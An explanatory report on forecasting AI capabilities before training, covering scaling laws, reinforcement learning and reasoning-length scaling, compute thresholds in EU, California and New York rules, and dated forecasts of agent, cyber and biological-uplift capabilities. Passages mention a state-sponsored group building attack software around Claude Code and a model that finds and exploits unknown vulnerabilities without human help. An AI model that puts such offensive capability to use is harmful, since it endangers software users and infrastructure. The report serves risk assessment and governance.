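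With that much effective compute and a slowdown of 53, the formula predicts that a model's text should pass as human for about 2,900 tokens, or half a typical scientific paper. The low and high slowdown values give about 540 and 16,000 tokens. In the middle case, transformative AI would still require more than 100,000 times as much effective compute.

Yet AI systems have already solved famous open problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released with a version for the proof checker Lean. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026. These proofs show that language models can do more than restate what is known. But they don't confirm that indistinguishability implies competence, because nobody first showed that the models' mathematical writing was indistinguishable from a mathematician's.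 The proofs also depend partly on reinforcement learning after pretraining, which the Chinchilla formula doesn't cover.

The proofs don't contradict the bound either, since it allows a model to become competent with much less compute. Liu had used the same formula to calculate that a model would need two billion times GPT-4's compute to write a passable 4,000-word paper, at a cost of about 200 years of global economic output. From this, Liu drew the stronger conclusion that the first artificial general intelligence would not be a scaled-up GPT and would need something more, such as better data or a better architecture. This conclusion was reasonable for imitation, but it did not show how soon models could do original mathematics by other means.

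The bound has hardly been tested as a forecast of transformative AI. GPT-4's training compute exceeded the lowest figure in the table, 6 × 10^24 FLOP, without causing a second industrial revolution, which counts against that figure's combination of a short required length and a very slow judge. All the other figures exceed the compute that anyone is likely to have used so far. Epoch AI's simulation combined the adjusted bound with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. It gave a median arrival date of 2029 and a 57% chance of arrival by 2030, so it is too early to say whether the forecast was wrong.

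The bound was therefore not very informative. It gave a reason to think that some amount of compute would suffice if the scaling law held and the floor was right, but that amount could be anywhere from 10^25 to 10^45 FLOP. The bound is even less useful for deciding which training runs are too small to be dangerous, because that requires a lower bound on the compute a capability needs, and a model can acquire a capability long before its writing passes as human.

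## Capabilities added after pretraining

At best, pretraining loss predicts a model's skills at the end of pretraining. Developers then train the model further, let it reason at length before it answers, and connect it to tools and other software. All of these can raise its scores on downstream tasks without changing its pretraining loss.

Much of the training after pretraining is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises, and the training makes successful attempts more likely.

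### How much compute reinforcement learning takes

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the compute used in pretraining. It also reports that reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. A chart xAI presented at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning had taken about as much compute as pretraining. Leading developers seldom publish such figures, so the current share is uncertain.

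### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the share of problems a model solves, R, as the compute C spent on reinforcement learning grows:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B the steepness. If B is 2, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, the model has made 20% of that gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

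Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the model's performance on test problems over the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted its performance over the rest. But the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve forecasts progress on similar problems.

The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, using higher numerical precision in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but also raised the ceiling. Two developers could therefore start from the same pretrained model and end up with models that have quite different capabilities.

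Forecasts are less reliable on other kinds of problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* by fitting curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then extending the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. They compared the sigmoid with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, the pattern Meta reported for its Muse Spark model. The two were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while one also trained on coding problems levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Both curves predicted mathematics results well but were less accurate on coding and planning tests.

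### Pretraining loss and the final score

Reinforcement learning might still leave the forecast intact if it added a predictable amount to whatever pretraining had achieved. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this on chess, where they could afford to vary both stages. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games and fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Models of four of these sizes then went through reinforcement learning on puzzles. Their law for the puzzle score is

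R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute for reinforcement learning in FLOP. The function f gives the score at 10^20 FLOP, and g the gain from each tenfold increase.

Models with lower pretraining loss tended to score higher, and the correlation strengthened with more reinforcement learning. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP and 0.99 at 10^20. Loss predicted scores after reinforcement learning better than scores before it. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. A language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

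This is good evidence that loss remains informative after reinforcement learning when the data and the recipe stay fixed. However, developers change both between generations, and a forecaster also needs to know C. Knowing C matters more as compute budgets grow. For the chess model with 20 million parameters, the share of compute best spent on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute increased.

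### Longer reasoning

In OpenAI's charts for o1, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from roughly 20% to 80% as longer reasoning increased the compute used per answer about a hundredfold. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%.

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, explain such gains with a model they call directed stochastic skill search. A task requires m skills in a fixed order. At each step of its reasoning, the model picks the right skill with probability d and applies it successfully with probability p, so it makes progress with probability r = d × p. A failed step wastes tokens but never undoes earlier progress. The model finishes the task if it has at least m successes in the T steps it can afford:

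P = Σ (T choose j) × r^j × (1 − r)^(T − j), with j running from m to T

Pretraining loss enters through p, which follows a sigmoid in the loss. For a task with five skills, the formula gives these success rates:

| Steps allowed | Smaller model (r = 5%) | Larger model (r = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 4% |
| 50 | 10% | 57% |
| 100 | 56% | 98% |

A benchmark would show no difference between the two models with five steps, but with 50 the larger one would seem to have acquired a new ability. Longer reasoning can therefore make a capability emerge at a smaller model size, and a forecast based on short answers would overestimate the size needed.

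The table also shows why adding the logarithms of training and inference compute can make sense. The smaller model with 100 steps does about as well as the larger one with 50 because, when r is small, success depends almost entirely on r × T, and therefore on log r + log T. If r grows as a power of training compute, models with the same weighted sum of log training compute and log inference compute should perform about equally well. In simulations by Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, lines of equal performance were roughly straight when plotted on these logarithms, as other researchers had found for the board game Hex. If a thousandfold increase in inference compute improved performance as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute, for example, a forecaster could convert planned inference compute into extra training compute and use an ordinary scaling curve.

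The conversion fails if the model lacks one of the required skills, since r is zero for that skill and no amount of reasoning helps. It also overstates the gain if early mistakes mislead the model later. The exchange rate varies with the model and the difficulty of the task, so researchers have to measure it for each combination. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues chose constants that made their curves resemble published ones for o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the resemblance is not an independent test.

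### Tools and agent software

A model can do more when software lets it run programs, search files and check its own results. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call the improvement from such software "systems gain". They argue that most of it is now routine, but that some systems can do much more than their base model alone. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built elaborate attack software around Anthropic's Claude Code.

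No scaling curve supports these examples. The closest thing to a measurement that Goemans and colleagues cite is from Davidson and colleagues (2023), who report that specialised data could improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. Gains from software are hard to forecast because outsiders write much of it after a model's release, and writing it costs little compared with pretraining. Goemans and colleagues also suggest that complex agent software may help strong models more than weak ones. If so, measuring the gain on today's model would underestimate the gain on the next one, a difficulty that legal thresholds based on training compute share.

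### Forecasting emergence by fine-tuning

A small amount of post-training can also serve as a forecasting tool. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, noticed that a model fine-tuned on a task begins to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than one that only sees a few examples in its prompt. The more examples it trains on, the earlier this happens. They described the pattern with two equations:

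1. Score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B. The score stays at B until the pretraining loss L falls below the threshold E, then rises in a straight line with slope A.
2. E = k × (log D)^α + c. The threshold depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples, with k, α and c as fitted constants.

Researchers fine-tuned many saved copies of a small model on different amounts of data and fitted both equations together. Setting D, the amount of fine-tuning data, to the few examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the loss at which a model should begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

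The researchers tested the equations by fitting them to copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checking the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. Without the later copies of the small model, they could still predict emergence on MMLU using 4.3 times less compute than the first model to pass the threshold. The reduction was 3.9 times for GSM8K, 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

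This is one of the few methods that works when every available model scores at chance. But a tolerance of 0.1 nats is large. The first model to pass the MMLU threshold was trained with about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and by the Chinchilla formula, lowering its loss by 0.1 nats would take roughly nine times as much compute. A forecast could therefore count as a success even if its error, measured in compute, was larger than the distance it looked ahead, although many of the actual errors were much smaller.

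Snell and colleagues also predicted that the ability to solve problems in APPS, a hard programming benchmark, would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16% of the problems, and none of them is that large, so nobody can check the prediction. They add that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

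It is unclear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. Fine-tuning may bring out a skill that the small model already has, or it may speed up learning that more pretraining would eventually have produced.

### Drawing out skills or creating them

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities. Some think it draws out skills that the model already has after pretraining. The main evidence for this view comes from tests that give models many attempts at each problem and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved results on the first attempt, but that the original model did as well or better when given enough attempts. Cheng and colleagues usually found the same with 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics.

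Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, provide a theory that fits this view. They argue that success after pretraining depends on coverage, which is whether the model gives good answers enough probability to produce them in a realistic number of attempts. Average loss can hide this. Suppose each question has one right answer. Model A gives it a probability of 1 in 55 every time. Model B is certain of it on 80% of questions and gives it about 1 in 500 million on the rest. Both have an average loss of about 4 nats per answer, but the share of questions they solve is very different:

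| Attempts per question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 80% |
| 10 | 17% | 80% |
| 100 | 84% | 80% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 80% |

Reinforcement learning needs successful attempts to reinforce. Model A will produce some on every question, but model B will produce almost none on the hardest fifth. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the excess entropy kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage better predicted success over many attempts. They also prove that next-token prediction tends to improve coverage faster than it improves the loss, which would help explain why pretraining prepares models so well for reinforcement learning.

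By contrast, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported in *ProRL* that a model with 1.5 billion parameters found new solution strategies after about 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning combined skills from pretraining into new ones. Cheng and colleagues tested a planning task called BoxNet, which their base model rarely solved. Training on mathematics alone raised the model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts.

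In chess, Shen and colleagues saw both effects. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This may be why the larger models hardly improved when they had 16 attempts.

None of these results proves that a skill is new. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. Raising its success rate to 1% makes a solution nearly certain, so an existing ability looks new. Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies that a model used on 240 questions before and after training. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy absent from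 the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies may not be new either, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts in 44% of cases.

If post-training only draws out skills the model already has, pretraining sets the limit. A forecaster could sample small models thousands of times, extrapolate the rate of rare successes to the planned model, and treat the result as an estimate of what post-training could make reliable. If post-training also creates skills, no measurement of the pretrained model gives that limit. The forecaster would need a scaling curve for reinforcement learning in the relevant field, and two models with the same loss and coverage could end up with different skills depending on which problems their developers chose for training.

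In practice, the two views may be hard to tell apart in the cases where a warning would be most useful. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts has the skill in some sense, but a forecaster who took a thousand samples would almost certainly see no successes.

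## What compute-based rules need from a forecast

To regulate a model before it can do harm, governments have to act before anyone can test it. The EU, California and New York therefore use training compute, which a developer knows roughly before a run begins. Each has set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which extra duties apply. None of the three imposes a general duty on developers to predict a particular model's capabilities before training it.

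### The EU threshold and how to contest it

Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model above that figure counts as having "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission enforces these duties, including with fines, from 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

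The first duty usually arises before training. Under the European Commission's current text of Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or it becomes clear that it will. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, tell providers to estimate the total training compute before the large pretraining run starts and to notify then if the estimate is above the threshold. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. It doesn't have to include a prediction of the model's abilities, and Article 52 doesn't require the provider to wait for a reply before training.

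Forecasts matter only if the provider contests the classification. It should then report the model's actual or expected benchmark results, and the guidelines mention scaling analyses as a possible basis. They also strongly advise providers to describe the model's architecture, parameter count, data treatment, training techniques and likely tools. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Planned safeguards are not grounds for exemption. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify it again.

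So the only forecast of a particular model's capabilities that EU law provides for comes from a company that benefits if the forecast is low. The provider has to show that the model won't be among the most advanced, a level the Commission expects to rise over time. That isn't what matters most for safety, because a model could fall well short of that level and still give substantial help with a cyberattack. The Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, but only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

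### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a model could cross the threshold after pretraining.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that sets out how they manage catastrophic risks. They must update it at least once a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). All developers of models above the threshold must also publish a transparency report on each model, and large developers must include their assessments of catastrophic risk. The Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of SB 53 (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk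 that the model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The report is due before deployment, as the bill summary by LegiPlex notes, when the developer can already test the finished model. The word "foreseeable" therefore does not require developers to foresee the risk before training.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same figure of 10^26. Starting in January 2027, the developers it covers must publish safety plans and report incidents, but they don't have to forecast capabilities.

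### Forecasting in the Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a forecast. The Code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

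Under that chapter (hosted by the Future of Life Institute as *Safety & Security Chapter*), a signatory divides each major risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and defined by capabilities, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do. The signatory then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. The signatory must state the estimate's assumptions and uncertainties.

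These estimates are about a company's future and don't predict the result of a particular run. Suppose a company estimates a 50% chance of reaching its next tier for biological risk within a year, and plans two large runs in that time. The estimate doesn't show which run is likely to reach the tier, or whether post-training would reach it instead. Postponing a run would also change the estimate, even if the company had learned nothing new about scaling.

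The timing of these estimates is better than their content. A signatory must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, so the estimates could reach the EU's AI Office near the start of a run. The full report on the model, including test results, is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. In between, signatories run lighter tests at points they choose, which they may define by training compute.

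Other provisions on forecasting are weaker. The chapter suggests forecasting trends in compute and algorithmic efficiency as one of several ways to gather information. A company's report on a model must outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how the capabilities of later versions may differ. Signatories must also allow a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been. That would be a good reason to record forecasts and score them later, but the chapter doesn't explicitly require this for the estimated dates.

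### What developers commit to

Outside the Code, developers mostly commit to testing. Goemans and colleagues describe frontier developers' frameworks as focused on assessing and reducing risks before deployment. Usually, the company names an indicator of danger and the safeguards it will need if a model reaches that indicator. The obvious way to measure the indicator is to test a model that already exists. By then the company has paid for training, its staff may be using the model, and a thief could copy the parameters.

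Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. Most also scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had identified.

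Companies that score low on these criteria may still make forecasts without promising to in a public document. OpenAI extrapolated GPT-4's programming score from much smaller models. But vague thresholds make a forecast hard to use. If a company predicts that a model will not pose a "severe" risk, two people could read the same test results and disagree about whether the prediction was right. Commitments may become more specific as companies apply the Code. An example framework by the evaluation organisation METR (2025), based mainly on the Code, has a section for estimates of when models will reach higher tiers.

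### Why regulators use compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the best-known defence of such thresholds, Heim and Koessler argue that training compute correlates with capabilities and risk, is easy to quantify, can be measured early, and can be verified by outsiders. They recommend using it as a first filter to select models for closer examination, but not to determine which safeguards a model needs, because it is an imperfect proxy for risk. The EU threshold largely works this way, since exceeding it leads to evaluations and a company can contest the result. In its guidelines, the Commission also calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" (quoted by Slaughter and May).

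Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, replies that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker argues that thresholds require us to predict which abilities emerge at which scale much better than we can. The scaling laws for loss support this criticism. The Chinchilla formula puts the lowest reducible loss a developer can reach at about 0.15 nats for 10^25 FLOP and 0.11 for 10^26, with a smooth curve between them, so we can't tell from these values whether models become dangerous at either scale.

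Heim and Koessler can accept all this, because a filter only needs to let few dangerous models through, not mark the point where danger begins. Models that do much more with the same compute are a bigger problem for their argument. The roughly tenfold difference in efficiency between Llama 2 and BLOOM is as large as the gap between the EU and California thresholds. Post-training, longer reasoning and better tools can widen such differences further. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, so it could add a lot of capability without taking on a provider's duties.

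Regulators could instead define the models they regulate by capability, as Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) define frontier AI in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, with no fixed compute threshold. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, they recommend setting capability thresholds in advance and testing models against them before deployment. This follows the risk more closely than compute does. But a regulator can't apply such a definition to a model that doesn't exist yet unless someone can forecast its capabilities, which is the main reason compute is still attractive.

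### How a fixed threshold drifts

A FLOP count also becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one case, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell by a factor of 750 in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

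These are costs of running a model, and the training compute needed for a given result has probably fallen more slowly. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for better algorithms was a factor of about three a year. The table starts with a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP of training and applies both rates:

| Years later | Compute needed if it falls threefold a year | Compute needed if it falls 13-fold a year |
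|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

A capability that first appears at California's threshold can appear at the EU's about two years later at the slower rate, or 11 months later at the faster rate. Falling running costs also matter for safety, because someone who can afford 13 times as many attempts may succeed with a model that was not good enough before. A training-compute threshold doesn't reflect that change.

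As developers spend more compute, more models pass the EU threshold. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In July 2025 they warned that the threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarizes the July 2026 amendments to the Act and doesn't mention a new threshold.

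Raising the threshold would give regulators fewer models to examine, but it would also exempt more models with capabilities that seemed dangerous a year or two earlier. Whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. If regulators want to watch the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as those models use more compute. If they want to catch every model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, it should fall as the compute needed for that ability falls, and it would soon cover a very large number of harmless models.

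### Five requirements for a useful forecast

A forecast of capabilities could help regulators tell the harmless models from the dangerous ones, whichever way the threshold moves. To be of use for a decision about a planned run, it would have to meet these requirements:

1. It names a capability and a test for it. "Advanced biology" is too vague, while "scores above 60% on this set of laboratory tasks" is something one can check. The forecast should also specify the conditions, since results depend on tools and reasoning time. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what somebody with given resources could get a model to do in a given time.

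2. The developer makes it before the run and gives it a date. The EU notification would be a natural occasion, because the provider has already planned the run and estimated its compute. This rules out methods that need the first part of the run or the finished model's benchmark scores.

3. It states an error range, preferably in compute. Suppose the forecast is that a capability will appear somewhere between 3 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^28 FLOP, with every equal ratio within that range equally likely. The chance that a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP will produce it is then 56%, which hardly helps anyone decide. A small error in a benchmark score can hide a range as wide as this.

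4. Its rates of false alarms and misses are known. Imagine that 20 planned runs pass the threshold in a year and two of them will produce the capability. A method that misses 10% of such runs and raises a false alarm on 20% of the others will flag between five and six runs on average, and only about a third of those will deserve it. There is also a 19% chance that it misses at least one of the two. Establishing such rates takes many past cases. If a method had caught all of five earlier cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, using a 95% upper limit. It would take 29 cases without a miss to bring that limit down to 10%. Few dangerous capabilities have appeared often enough, so researchers would have to measure the rates mainly on harmless ones, such as programming skills, and assume that the dangerous ones behave similarly.

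5. A regulator can check the inputs. These include the compute estimate, the results of the small training runs and the mixture of training data. The EU guidelines already advise companies to submit much of this when they contest a classification. Small runs are cheap enough that a regulator could train a few of the models again and refit the curve. It should also keep every forecast it receives, including those for models that turned out to be harmless, because a company that publishes only its successful forecasts can make a poor method look reliable.

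## Forecasting dangerous capabilities before a training run

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that a developer can unintentionally give a model skills in deception, cyberattack or weapons design. New capabilities often surprise a model's developers. Since 2023, several groups have tried to forecast such capabilities or proposed ways to do so, and some of the forecasts are now old enough to check.

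### Dated forecasts for agents

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) predicted how the best AI agents would score on three tests about a year later. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix reported bugs in real software. Cybench contains tasks from professional security competitions, and RE-Bench contains open-ended machine-learning research problems on which human experts score 1.

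They fitted a straight line to the release dates of leading models and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers. They used a sigmoid curve to convert ratings into test scores. They made a low forecast for agents running on simple software and a high forecast for agents whose software other teams had tuned to the test. The software made a large difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with the simple version and 62% with the best public one.

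Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the actual results for 2025 and compares them with a survey of 421 people, most of them at an early stage of a career in AI. The table shows both sets of forecasts:

| Test | Best score at the time of the survey | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median, for the end of 2025 | Best score by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
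| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% with OpenAI's o3) | 54% low, 87% high | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% low, 66% high | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 (low only) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Both groups' forecasts were slightly too high for ordinary programming and far too low for security. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents didn't extrapolate the existing trend on Cybench, and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

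Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when agents would reach particular scores. They expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview close to that date, on 7 April 2026, and it scored 93.9% (Bennett, 2026, *Claude Mythos Preview*). They expected 90% on Cybench around December 2026, with an interval starting in April 2026. Mythos Preview scored 100% about eight months early, at the very edge of the interval (*Overview*, a summary of the model's documentation). On RE-Bench, they expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model passed that score a year early, within the interval, at least on the five of the seven tasks it attempted.

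They had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because nearly all the models in their data came before developers began training models to reason at length. A more basic problem for regulators is that the method predicts when some developer will have a capability, and can't distinguish one planned run from another. Pimpale and colleagues did test versions that start from training compute, but in forecasts of past scores the best of these had a typical error of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for the best version that started from the release date. Some of those forecasts were for only two months ahead, so the tests don't show how either version performs over a year.

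The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The mean squared error of the three forecasts was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, although a single 30% forecast isn't wrong merely because the event happened. According to Epoch AI, many respondents correctly doubted that models would invent new kinds of threat, but underestimated how much models would help people without expertise. These respondents expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else, so the mistake probably didn't come from general scepticism about AI.

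### Extrapolating task length

Another approach is to extrapolate time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have no upper limit, unlike percentage scores, so researchers can follow them from one generation of models to the next. The forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. A one-hour horizon will grow to eight hours in two years if it doubles every eight months, but to 64 hours if it doubles every four.

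The UK government has halved its estimate of how long AI cyber capabilities take to double, from eight months to four, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* from the AI policy think tank IAPS. Anyone who had extrapolated from the older rate would have expected much weaker cyber capabilities from 2026 models.

Forecasters also have to translate task length into the ability to carry out real attacks. The *Security Forecast* from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI development, projected a "hacking horizon" from Cybench scores and tried to correct for competition problems being much easier than the average real hacking task. A model has now solved all of Cybench, so the score can't show any further growth in the horizon. The size of the correction remains a matter of judgment.

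### Rare outputs and human uplift

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make a narrower forecast of whether a trained model that behaves safely in a small test will produce a harmful answer once millions of people use it. For each query, they estimate the probability p of a harmful answer, which can be far too small to notice in ordinary testing. They then look at how the highest p grows with the number of queries. Under their scaling law, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold.

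Suppose p is one in a million for the riskiest of 100 queries and one in 10,000 for the riskiest of 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, p is about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude, the method underestimated the highest risk in about a third of cases. These are good results, but they assume that later queries resemble the test queries, which may not hold for attackers who adapt to the model. The method also needs the finished model, and it gives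 no dated prediction that could be checked against the models of 2026.

For risk assessment, a more relevant quantity is uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person can do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as a ratio U, the performance of people with the model divided by that of people with only ordinary tools. Trials with people take months, so they propose predicting U for a new model from its scores on public benchmarks:

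U = β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

Vaccaro and colleagues have not fitted this equation, and there is little data to fit it to. Their list of public studies contains nine values of U, from 0.94 to 2.5, all for biological tasks. The studies used different tasks and grading, and several didn't report how many people took part. U is also infinite if people can do nothing without the model, which is the most alarming case. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that case as a separate warning flag, which a regression on U can't predict.

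Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview shows how such a regression could fail. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had up to 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Participants averaged 5.6 critical failures with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 clearly outperformed Opus 4.5 on a separate test of biological sequence design, so a regression on that score would have predicted fewer failures with Opus 4.6. The difference between the Opus models may be due to chance, since each group had only ten people, or to the Opus 4.5 group having four days instead of three. But data this noisy would also make the regression hard to fit.

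### The warning before Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case of a large jump in a dangerous capability. Anthropic decided against general release mainly because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and gave access only to selected partners for defensive work.

In its overview of that decision, Anthropic says that early signs during training suggested the model would have very strong general capabilities. The company therefore held, for the first time, a 24-hour safety review before allowing wide internal use of an early version, which began on 24 February 2026. Its tests then showed a striking leap in cyber capabilities. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

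The earliest warning that Anthropic reports came during training and concerned general ability. The specific warning about cyberattacks came from tests of a model that already existed. The overview mentions no forecast from before the run. Anthropic may have made one privately, but it evidently didn't lead the company to announce a restriction before the tests. The company's voluntary safety policy didn't require the restricted release either.

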